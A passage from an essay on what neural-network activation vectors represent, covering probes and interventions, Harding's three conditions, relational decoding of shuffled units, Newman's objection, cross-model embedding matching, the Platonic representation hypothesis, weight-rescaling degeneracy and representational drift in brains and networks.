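The animal probe used only unit 1, so erasing the probe's direction sets that unit to zero. The centroids become (0, 0.2) for cat, (0, 0.4) for dog and (0, 0.3) for truck. The truck now lies between the two animals, so no linear probe can separate it from both. In larger layers another linear probe may still succeed, so iterative null space projection keeps training probes and erasing their directions until no linear probe succeeds.

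Harding points out two weaknesses in this method. A non-linear probe may still find the erased property. In our example, it could check whether unit 2 is between 0.25 and 0.35, which is true only of trucks. Erasing one property can also damage others. Before the erasure, the rule "cat if h₁ − h₂ is above 0.5, otherwise dog" separated cats, at 0.7, from dogs, at 0.3. Afterwards the values are −0.2 and −0.4, and the rule classifies both as dogs. If the network then makes more mistakes, it may be because it can no longer distinguish cats from dogs, rather than because it has lost the distinction between animals and trucks.

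We can also move a vector along a direction instead of erasing that direction. Adding the animal direction (0.7, 0) to the truck centroid gives (0.8, 0.3), halfway between cat and dog, so the output should change from "truck" to one of the animals. Lampinen and colleagues did the same with the easy and hard features. Shifting the vectors along a feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test string, and changed its answers about the other feature only when the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. The network's answers therefore depended completely on the hard feature, although it accounted for little of the variance.

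A third method replaces the vector for one input with the vector for another input that differs in only one property. Such pairs of inputs are hard to find among photographs. Harding adds that the method assumes the replacement vector represents its own input correctly, which may be what we want to test. Gradient methods don't need pairs. They calculate how changing the vector would alter a probe's loss, then adjust the vector until the probe gives the desired answer. Harding also suggests training probes for other properties and penalizing any change in their answers.

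### Harding's three conditions

Harding combines probes and interventions into a test of whether a layer represents a property Z, such as whether the input shows an animal. There are three conditions:

1. Information: the layer's activation vectors carry information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

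A successful probe establishes the first condition, and its loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If half the photographs show animals, knowing whether a particular photograph shows one provides 1 bit of information. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new photographs therefore shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits of that information. In Harding's account, control tasks help show whether a probe uses the vector in the way the later layers do. Those layers presumably don't work by memorization, so a probe that can memorize is a poor model of how they use the vector.

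The second condition requires an intervention that reduces the information about Z while leaving other properties alone. The output should then get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If we erase the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

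We can test for misrepresentation by correcting the vector and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose we change the vector so that probes identify the word as a noun. If the model is then more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original vector misrepresented the word. The test is less informative for class labels in a classifier's last hidden layer, because moving any vector there far enough towards the dog centroid will produce the output "dog". It works better for an intermediate property in an earlier layer, such as whether a shape is an ear or a horn.

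In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon summarize an argument by John Krakauer and William Ramsey that a state can pass similar tests in neuroscience just by causally linking input to behaviour, and that the evidence should depend on how later processing uses the state. Harding's second condition partly meets this demand, because it requires the output to change in a way that makes sense for the property in question. But Ramsey's automatic tap might also pass, since it relies on information from its sensor and would work better if we corrected a false reading. Anyone who agrees with Ramsey that the sensor is only a trigger will not accept these conditions as sufficient.

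### Matching methods to accounts

Williams and colleagues observe that Harding's tests belong with theories that base content on information, and that other methods may suit structural theories. Probes suit the view that a state represents what it reliably tracks, especially if we train them on one set of conditions and test them on another. If a probe trained on cats photographed from the front in daylight also recognizes cats from the side at dusk, the layer responds to cats in a stable way that later layers could use. The ratio of variation within items to variation between them measures the same stability and doesn't require a probe.

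A probe can succeed if the classes are separable, even if they are not arranged according to their similarities, so its success is weak evidence for a relational account. RSA and CKA compare arrangements, so they are better suited to testing whether a layer's structure corresponds to human judgements or to another network's structure.

Even if RSA or CKA found a perfect match between arrangements, the relational account would still have two gaps. These methods compare structures without intervening on them, so they can't show that the network uses the distances. Like Laakso and Cottrell's measure, they also rely on the investigator to label each vector with the input that caused it. Lässig's decoder tries to avoid these labels by identifying classes from their relations alone.

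## Identifying classes from relations alone

Suppose we have a trained digit classifier whose ten output units are in random order. We have no images to run through it, so we can't see which unit responds to sevens, but we can examine its weights. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether the relations among such units are enough to identify the digit each one represents.

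The question came from the study of consciousness. The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that reads it. Lässig thinks a conscious state can't be like that, because the brain state of seeing a red square could not equally be the state of seeing a green triangle. If so, something about the state itself must determine its content, and relations among the parts of the system might do this. Lässig claims only that digit classifiers can show whether relations can determine content, not that the classifiers are conscious.

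Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I once we know the representation R. For a given R, we calculate

−Σ p(i|R) log₂ p(i|R), summed over the possible interpretations i

and then average over the representations. If R leaves all ten digits equally likely, the ambiguity is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If it leaves two equally likely, the ambiguity is 1 bit, and if it leaves only one, the ambiguity is zero.

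### Matching shuffled units

Lässig's networks had 784 input units (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 picture), two hidden layers of 50 units and ten output units. Lässig left 1,000 of them untrained, trained 1,000 in the standard way and trained 1,000 with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the hidden units at each training step. Training lasted two epochs, and the two trained groups classified digits about equally well.

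Each output unit has 50 incoming weights, which form a vector. The cosine of the angle between two units' vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Ten units have 45 such cosines, one for each pair. Lässig's decoders received only the table of cosines, with the units in shuffled order.

One decoder compares tables directly. It builds a reference table by averaging the tables of five networks whose units are in a known order. For each test network, it tries all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of the units and chooses the one whose table is closest to the reference. The distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

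Three classes have only six orderings. Suppose the reference cosines are 0.6 for cat and dog, −0.4 for cat and truck, and −0.1 for dog and truck. In the unlabelled network, the cosines are 0 for units A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and −0.5 for B and C.

| Cat | Dog | Truck | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 0.24 |
| A | C | B | 0.81 |
| B | A | C | 1.21 |
| A | B | C | 1.63 |
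| B | C | A | 1.86 |
| C | B | A | 2.01 |

The decoder would conclude that C is the cat unit, A the dog unit and B the truck unit.

The other decoder is a small transformer, a network that processes each row of the table in relation to the other rows. Lässig trained it on 800 networks to identify the digit belonging to one marked unit, then tested it on 200 more.

| Training of the digit networks | Matching all orderings | Learned decoder |
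|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

In the dropout networks, the true ordering was much closer to the reference than any other, while in the standard networks many wrong orderings were nearly as close. Lässig calculates that 38% accuracy, where chance is 10%, guarantees only a small reduction in ambiguity, from 3.3 bits to at most 2.9. Lässig suggests that dropout makes the arrangement more distinctive because a network that can't rely on any single hidden unit has to use shared features for similar digits.

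The perfect score comes from only ten test networks. A method that failed on a quarter of all dropout networks would still get ten out of ten right about once in 18 tries. But the difference between dropout and standard training is large and appears with both decoders.

The learned decoder did substantially worse when it received only the marked unit's own nine cosines, so the relations among the other units also help to identify the marked one.

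### Smaller sets, other networks and pixels

With only two of the ten units, matching did no better than chance, because the single cosine between them is the same whichever unit comes first. As Lässig added units one at a time, accuracy rose steadily relative to chance, reaching ten times chance, a perfect score, with all ten. Part of that rise is arithmetic, since a perfect score with three units is only three times chance.

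Matching also worked well between networks with different hidden layers (two of 50 units, two of 25, or one of 100), in all nine combinations of reference and test network. A separate decoder, trained to tell whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothing, was right for 99.8% of dropout networks and 84.3% of standard ones, where chance is 50%.

Lässig also shuffled the 784 input units and trained a decoder to predict how far each unit's pixel was from the centre of the picture. The decoder explained 84.4% of the variance in distance for standard networks and 69.5% for dropout networks. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 1.6 and 2.2 pixels, compared with 4.0 for always guessing the average distance. Lässig leaves open why dropout made decoding worse.

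A pixel's distance from the centre does not determine its position, since all four corners are equally far away. Part of the result may also have a mundane explanation. Pixels near the edge are blank in almost every picture of a digit, and training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the weights from those pixels stay close to their random starting values. The decoder could therefore place many of those pixels near the edge just by detecting that training had barely changed their weights.

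### What the labelled networks contribute

Both decoders start from networks whose units already have labels. Lässig needs labels only for these reference networks, which is an improvement on Laakso and Cottrell's measure. But the experiments show only that networks trained on the same task develop similar arrangements, so that labels can be transferred from one network to another, and not that an arrangement could supply the labels on its own.

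Lässig considers the objection that the decoders are external, like the program that reads a picture file, and replies that a picture format is an arbitrary convention, while the decoders discover structure already in the networks, which is why they work on networks they were not trained on. The reply is right about the structure, since decoding from untrained networks stayed at or near chance. But the decoders still supply the class names, just as someone who identifies an unlabelled map of Iceland by its coastline gets the name from an atlas.

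Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, distinguishes structure that a network discovers in the world from structure that its design and training impose. At least some of the structure that the decoder finds comes from how the network was trained. The digits were the same with and without dropout, but the arrangements differed enough to move accuracy from 38% to 100%.

The relations identify a unit's role among the ten, but many different sets of ten things could fill those roles. In a variation on the experiment, we could move every pixel of every picture to a new place by one fixed rule, so that the sevens look like random specks. A fully connected network has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so if we rearrange its starting weights by the same rule, training will proceed exactly as before and all 45 cosines will be the same. The decoder will still label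 a unit "7" even though it responds only to specks. We could recognise those specks as sevens only because we know how they were made.

Lässig acknowledges a version of this problem. The experiments measure H(I|R, C), where C is a context that includes the kind of network, the dataset and the property to decode. Lässig thinks a universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, could learn to infer the context too, and cites the test with digits and clothing. But the decoder in that test had only two possibilities to choose between, and it also learned from labelled examples. No decoder of this kind could separate the ordinary digits from the scrambled ones, because their tables are identical.

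The relations are also among weights, which are the same for every input picture, while most accounts of content concern activation vectors. Lässig treats the weights as a stable substitute. This is fairly reasonable for the output layer, because a unit's weights determine which hidden vectors activate it. The networks were also trained for only two epochs. If they trained until their classes were equidistant, every ordering would fit equally well and matching would fail.

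### Newman's objection

The scrambled digits are an example of an older problem. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we learn from science only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that we would then learn almost nothing about the world. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that Newman relied on a theorem of logic: for any given structure, the members of any collection of the right size stand in relations that have that structure.

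Ten teacups are enough for the proof. We can pair each teacup with one output unit of a digit network, and say that two teacups are "linked to degree 0.3" if the cosine between their units is 0.3. The teacups then have the same structure as the output layer. If a layer represented whatever shared its structure, it would represent the teacups as well as the digits, and every other collection of ten things. Claiming that some relations among some things have this structure therefore amounts to claiming only that there are ten things.

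*Structural Representation Again* (2013) sets out the two assumptions the objection depends on. The first is that a relation is just a list of the things it holds between, so that "linked to degree 0.3" is as good a relation as "heavier than". The second is that the claim about structure covers all such relations, however artificial. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have the structure, which tells us only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of particular relations, so we learn something substantial about how the things are related, but not which things they are.

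Most defenders of structural accounts therefore specify the relations in advance. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* answers Newman in this way, by comparing how similar experiences seem with how far apart the corresponding patterns of brain activity are. These two relations could easily have failed to match, so finding a match is informative. Requiring the relation in the world to be visual similarity also excludes the teacups, because ten teacups off a shelf are very unlikely to resemble one another in the same pattern as the digits.

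Once we specify that the relation is visual similarity, content no longer depends on structure alone. This restriction also doesn't rule out every alternative. If we measure visual similarity pixel by pixel, the scrambled digits are exactly as similar to one another as the ordinary ones, because rearranging the pixels of two pictures in the same way doesn't change how many pixels differ between them.

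*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) rules out trivial correspondences by requiring that a system be able to exploit the structure. This requirement would exclude the teacups too, because their invented links have no effect on anything. But the network trained on scrambled digits uses its structure just as much as the ordinary network does.

### What asymmetry adds

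Lässig attributes the failure with two units to symmetry. A structure is symmetric if we can rearrange some of its parts and leave every relation unchanged. Otherwise it is asymmetric and can match another structure in at most one way. If an asymmetric network A matched network B in two different ways, we could map A to B by one and back by the other. This would rearrange A's units without changing their relations, which would make A symmetric, a contradiction.

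The classic example is colour. *inverting qualia with group theory* discusses someone whose colour experiences are inverted because the red–green and yellow–blue axes of their colour space are swapped. If the four colours lie at the corners of a square, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue, eight labellings fit the distances equally well, including the swapped one, so the ambiguity is 3 bits. If yellow then moves slightly towards red, parallel to the red–green axis, only one labelling preserves the distances, and the inversion would be detectable.

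So if we already know that the units stand for digits, asymmetry can determine which unit stands for which digit. Lässig's 100% shows that dropout networks are asymmetric enough for this. But asymmetry doesn't help determine whether the units stand for digits, scrambled digits or unrelated objects, which is what Newman's objection is about.

In practice, the asymmetry also has to be larger than the variation between networks. The standard networks' tables were presumably asymmetric too, since 45 measured cosines are almost never exactly equal, but the differences were too small or too inconsistent to identify the right ordering reliably.

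### Matching pictures with words

Lässig's reference networks had learned the same task as the test networks. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried the harder case of using language models as the reference. For each class, they averaged a vision model's vectors for the pictures and a language model's vectors for several phrases naming the class. Then, with no information about which name went with which pictures, they looked for the pairing that made the distances between the picture averages agree best with the distances between the name averages.

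Ten classes are few enough to check every pairing. Most combinations of models beat the 10% expected by chance. The best results came from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, which reached 80% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, an image dataset with the same ten classes. Finding the best pairing overall mattered. In one comparison, a faster search that got stuck on worse pairings was right only 38% of the time, while an exhaustive search was always right.

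Computing the class averages required labels to decide which pictures belonged together. Schnaus and colleagues avoided this by grouping the pictures with a clustering method that doesn't use labels, then matching the groups with names. With the best pair of models, the resulting classifier labelled 51.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, although no pictures paired with their names were used to build it. Ordinary training achieves far higher accuracy, but this is the closest any of these experiments comes to identifying content from relations alone.

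Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. For the larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to choose sets of classes whose distances from one another were similar in pictures and words. The results therefore show that some large sets can be matched, but not that a typical one can. The researchers name symmetry as one obstacle, since several pairings may fit equally well. They also point out that a concept such as freedom of speech has no obvious counterpart in pictures.

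These experiments reduce the need for labelled networks, but they still rely on words that have meanings because people use them, and on experimenters supplying the same ten classes on both sides. Distances can often show which class is which, but only with a list of the ten kinds of animal and vehicle to choose from.

### Translating between text models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) match individual texts instead of classes. Two text-embedding models usually give the same text quite unrelated vectors. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's vectors into the other's from a million vectors of each, taken from different texts. Training requires three things:

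- A separate network must be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original.
- Translation must preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec's translations by checking whether the closest of 8,192 vectors in the target model came from the same text. A random guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. Some of the models were so alike that their vectors matched without translation. For pairs built on different underlying models, untranslated vectors matched 0% of the time, and vec2vec's translations matched 82% to 100% of the time.

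The method needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million vectors from the first model, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair.

Here, with enough other vectors for comparison, a vector's relations to them can identify a single text out of thousands, not just a type of text. Two copies of the same text would still share a vector, as Minnow and Pickle did.

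The results were weaker with CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 35% for translations into CLIP's space and from 0% to 72% for translations out of it. Jha and colleagues still consider their findings strong evidence, at least for text, that models converge on a universal structure.

### Whether large models converge on one structure

That idea is a version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text, because all of them are modelling the same reality. The main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's ten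 nearest neighbours according to a language model, then calculated the share of items that appeared in both lists. The average share, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, was higher for more capable language models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that larger models can look more alike by chance. CKA gives unrelated vectors a higher score when they have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recorded the best score each time. If τ is the level that only 5% of these scores exceed and s is the real score, the corrected score is

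(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 to 0.17. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

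Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models converge in detail even on which items are nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be just another vehicle, because nothing closer is available. When they searched among 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model's ten nearest neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from an average of more than one shared item per search to fewer than one in every ten searches. In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so detailed agreement is possible, but it seems to occur mostly between models that learned from the same kind of data.

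When the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the collection, the overlap between pictures and text remained stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to a length somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend when capability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

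You, Jang and colleagues (2026) defend a broader convergence in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They point out that the overlap measure depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. For a fairer comparison, they link each model's items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and count the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also rose with capability after correction. They then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the two models. Under the mildest rule, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts as 0.91 of a link, but under a stricter one it counts as less than 0.0001. Stricter rules produced weaker agreement and a flatter trend with capability.

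The latest paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), attributes much of the disagreement to the measures used. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on every neighbour, but models can agree on neighbours and still differ on distances, so a pair can easily pass one test and fail another. Shi and colleagues find that about 88% of the links shared by two trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, which makes the trees weak evidence of agreement on a larger scale. They also find that CKA can still rise with language-model size after correction if one compares fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains an open question. They attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the larger collection, in which the ten nearest items are much closer and agreement is harder. That is a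 fair point, but it doesn't explain why agreement fell so much less for pairs of vision models under the same conditions.

If vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on details, that would explain the matching experiments quite well. Distances can be used to pair ten very different classes with their names, but they become less reliable as the classes become more numerous and more alike. Finer agreement is common between two text models, and there vec2vec can match individual texts. If content is based on distances, a vision model and a language model might then share the content *animal* but not *tabby cat*.

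Even complete convergence would not show what the models represent. Landau and Keren argue that it is compatible with a much weaker conclusion, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They recommend studying what those structures do in particular tasks. For example, the digit network trained on ordinary digits and the one trained on scrambled digits could match on every distance, although the second was never given a picture that anyone would recognize as a seven.

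## Changing the activations while keeping the similarities, and the reverse

In an ordinary trained network, the similarity account and the stability account usually assign the same contents, so we can't use the network's successes to decide between them. We can learn more from changes that alter the activation vectors but not the distances between them, or that alter the distances but not what the network responds to. In the small network with two hidden units, we can make both kinds of change by editing the weights, without affecting its answer to any photograph.

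### Two edits to the small network

First, suppose we swap the two hidden units, so that each has the other's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The average activation for photographs of cats changes from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.9). Each output unit adds up the same products in a different order, so every class score stays the same. The swap reflects the activation space across its diagonal, which preserves all distances.

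For the second edit, put the units back, multiply unit 2's incoming weights and bias by 5, and divide its outgoing weights by 5. If the total reaching the unit was t, it is now 5t, and for a ReLU unit

max(0, 5t) = 5 × max(0, t)

because multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign of t. For every photograph, the unit's activation is therefore exactly five times what it was. An output unit that used to receive the activation h through a weight v now receives 5h × v/5, which is still hv. Most other activation functions don't allow this. With tanh, a total of 0.2 gives 0.197 and a total of 1.0 gives 0.76, which is less than five times as much.

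| | Original | Units swapped | Unit 2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat centroid | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.9, 1.0) |
| Dog centroid | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.7, 2.0) |
| Truck centroid | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.5) |
| Cat to dog | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Cat to truck | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Dog to truck | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation with human ratings | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

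After the rescaling, cat and dog differ by 0.2 on unit 1 and by 1.0 on unit 2, so the distance between them is √(0.2² + 1.0²), or 1.02, and they are now the farthest pair. The three pairs rank 1, 3 and 2 in the human ratings, but 3, 2 and 1 in the new distances. The squared rank differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 6/(3 × 8) = −0.5. Any factor above about 4.5 would make cat and dog the farthest pair.

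### What the edits imply about content

On Churchland's second account, the swap doesn't change any contents, because the centroids still form the same triangle. A stability theorist can agree, since cats now produce (0.2, 0.9) as reliably as they used to produce (0.9, 0.2). The swap is a problem only for someone who thinks a particular vector has the same content in every network. Of the old centroids, the one for trucks is closest to the new cat centroid.

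The rescaling is a much bigger problem for the similarity account. If content depends on straight-line distances, then merely rescaling one unit has changed the content of the state for cats. That is hard to believe, since the network still gives the same probabilities as before for every possible photograph.

The account's defenders could instead measure the distance between two vectors by how much their class scores differ. Neither edit changes that distance. But content would then depend on what later layers do with the vectors, as it does for theorists who require the network to exploit its similarity structure.

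The rescaling also affects measured stability. Relative to unit 1, the views of the cat vary more on unit 2 than the centroids do, so the rescaling raises the ratio of variation within items to variation between them from 0.024 to 0.17 (0.048/0.282). By this measure, the layer's response to the cat becomes seven times less stable, although the network behaves as it did before. The stability theorist can fix this more easily, however, by measuring variation by its effect on the next layer, whose responses the rescaling doesn't change.

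### When the task fixes the similarities

Whether training would produce a network like the rescaled one depends on what it optimises for besides correct answers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked this out in *Not all solutions are created equal* for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. For an input x, the hidden vector is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. Both of our edits have this form. The dot products between hidden vectors are guaranteed to stay the same only if QᵀQ is the identity matrix, which is true of swaps, rotations and reflections but not of rescaling.

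Braun and colleagues then asked what happens if the weights must solve the task perfectly and also keep some quantity as small as possible.

| What the weights minimize | Similarities among hidden vectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | Almost arbitrary |
| The size of the whole map from input to output | Almost arbitrary |
| The size of the activations and the outgoing weights | Fixed by the training data |
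| The size of all the weights | Fixed by the training data |

Their example task was to place items in a hierarchy. With nothing else to minimize, they could choose weights that solved the task and also arranged the items' hidden vectors in the outline of an elephant. In the third case, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar vectors. In the fourth, the similarities between vectors reflected both the hierarchy and the inputs.

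Noise can replace an explicit requirement. Networks that are most robust to noisy inputs and networks that perform best on new examples both fall under the second row of the table, so their similarities remain almost arbitrary. Networks that are most robust to noise in their weights fall under the third row. An error in an outgoing weight does more damage when the activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an incoming weight does more damage when the outgoing weights are large, so the best solution keeps both activations and outgoing weights small. In our network, an error of 0.01 in one of unit 2's outgoing weights shifted a score for the average dog by 0.004 before the rescaling and by 0.02 after it.

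Braun and colleagues found much the same in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits. They altered one network so that its activations for 1,024 pictures, displayed together, looked like two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training picture. In eight trained networks, they also rescaled units, duplicated units and added units with no outgoing weights. These changes didn't affect the error on new digits, but made it rise faster when noise was added to the weights.

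The network's similarities followed the digit classes before they were deliberately altered to produce the elephants. Weight decay is one reason training might favour the original arrangement. Suppose unit 2's incoming weights and bias have a combined length of 1, and so do its outgoing weights. The squares of these two lengths add up to 2 before the rescaling and to 25 + 0.04 = 25.04 after it, so weight decay would gradually undo the edit. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that neural collapse, which also imposes a definite arrangement on the classes, needed weight decay in practice.

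### Degeneracy

Neuroscientists call a system degenerate if many different internal configurations produce the same behaviour. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, calculated the degeneracy of networks with one hidden layer. They showed that a broad class of edits that leave the output unchanged can affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. The wider the layer, the more these edits can change its similarities, up to a limit that doesn't depend on what the network computes.

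In ReLU networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images, the similarities can usually be brought as close as we like to perfect agreement or perfect disagreement with a chosen table of similarities. For example, one picture of each digit gives 45 pairs. With 44 more hidden units than it needs, a network could match any table of similarities for those ten pictures as closely as we like, or reverse it, without changing its output for any input. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's similarities resemble ours.

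If the weights must also be as small as possible, under certain conditions only one table of similarities is possible, and each feature counts in proportion to what it contributes to the output. Defenders of the similarity account could use this requirement to pick out the right distances. The drawback is that two networks with identical outputs could differ in content merely because one has larger weights than necessary.

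These results also weaken one explanation of why large models might converge on similar structures, namely that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues point out that models usually get larger as their tasks get harder, so the range of possible arrangements need not shrink.

In the conference keynote *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable*, Grant, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study this variety rather than treat it as a nuisance. Networks that behave identically now may differ in how well their learning transfers to new tasks, and withholding some of the training data can reveal the difference.

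Suppose we continue training only the outgoing weights of the original and rescaled networks, and take one step on a typical cat photograph. Each weight changes in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so the effect on any other photograph is proportional to the dot product of the two activation vectors. In the original network, the cat centroid's dot product is 0.71 with the dog centroid and 0.15 with the truck centroid, so the effect on trucks is 21% of the effect on dogs. In the rescaled network, the dot products are 2.63 and 1.59, so the effect on trucks is 60% of the effect on dogs. A similarity theorist can therefore reply that the change in distances does matter, because the two networks would learn differently. But this is a difference in how the networks would change with further training, and it is less clear that it should affect what their states represent now.

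### Drift in the brain

Something like the first edit seems to happen in brains. Over days or weeks, neurons change how they respond to a stimulus even though the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it as a change in the representation of a task that doesn't revert to an average and doesn't affect performance. The definition excludes learning, forgetting and random variation between trials.

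*Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex* (Deitch, Rubin and Ziv, 2021) analysed recordings of nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of hundreds of mice, which had watched the same natural movie in three sessions on different days. The researchers divided the movie into short intervals and treated the neurons' activity in each interval as a vector. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the vectors for the same interval resembled each other. But the similarities between the vectors for different intervals within a session stayed much the same from one session to the next.

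That second result comes from "pseudo-mice", which pool neurons from many animals. The tables were less stable when the analysis included fewer neurons, so the similarities may be stable only across a large population of neurons.

*Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) found a similar pattern in brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes in many sessions over a year. Because the scenes differed between sessions, Roth and Merriam fitted a model to each session and used it to simulate responses to the same 100 images. The simulated responses to an image grew less alike as the number of sessions between them increased (a correlation of −0.18), but the tables of dissimilarities between images did not (−0.01). The drift in responses was statistically clear but small.

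The change seems to have come mainly from slow shifts in the baseline activity at each location. Such a shift adds the same amount to the location's response to every image, so it can't change the straight-line distances between responses. Roth and Merriam measured dissimilarity by correlation, which these shifts can affect, so their result was not inevitable. Still, shifting the baseline is a milder change than swapping units.

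*Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex* reports that destroying 30 to 40 sound-responsive neurons in the auditory cortex of mice disturbed the population's map of sounds. The map recovered within days, mainly because neurons that had not responded to sounds began to do so.

Researchers disagree about how much drift there is. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* analyses data from the same public collection that Deitch and colleagues used, and finds that the similarity of responses depends on the animal's behavioural state. Deitch and colleagues had found that running speed and pupil size were similar across sessions. According to The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, about 100 neuroscientists who met to discuss drift reached little consensus.

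If the recordings are right, drift is the strongest evidence for the similarity account. The responses change, but the relations among them persist, and what the animal perceives apparently stays the same too. A stability theorist has to say that one vehicle gradually replaces another with the same content. The theorist can't treat each vehicle as stable for a day, because Deitch and colleagues also found drift between showings of the movie a few minutes apart.

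But stable similarities don't show that similarities determine content. Like Laakso and Cottrell's measure, the tables depend on labelling each vector with its cause. The same moments of the movie produced the responses in every session, so a stability theorist can explain why the content stayed the same by pointing to those causes.

### Drift in networks

Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*, reproduced this pattern in a network that learns without labels. For inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, the network minimizes the average over all pairs of

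(xᵢ · xⱼ − yᵢ · yⱼ)²

Rotating all the outputs together leaves the dot product of every pair the same, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions. When Qin and colleagues added noise to each weight update, the response to any one input drifted, but the table of similarities was almost unchanged after 50,000 steps. If activations can't be negative, not every rotation is allowed, but swapping units still preserves the dot products.

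The model also predicts that neurons drift in a coordinated way. Qin and colleagues tested this with recordings of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Cells that fired in neighbouring places tended to shift in the same direction, and cells that fired in distant places tended to shift in opposite directions. Independent drift would not have produced this correlation.

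Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the similarities in their model persist because of what the network minimizes, but a classifier's loss has no term for similarity. Braun and colleagues moved their linear networks at random among solutions to the same task. The similarities stayed fixed if the weights or activations were as small as possible, and otherwise fluctuated unpredictably. We therefore can't assume that a drifting classifier keeps its similarities.

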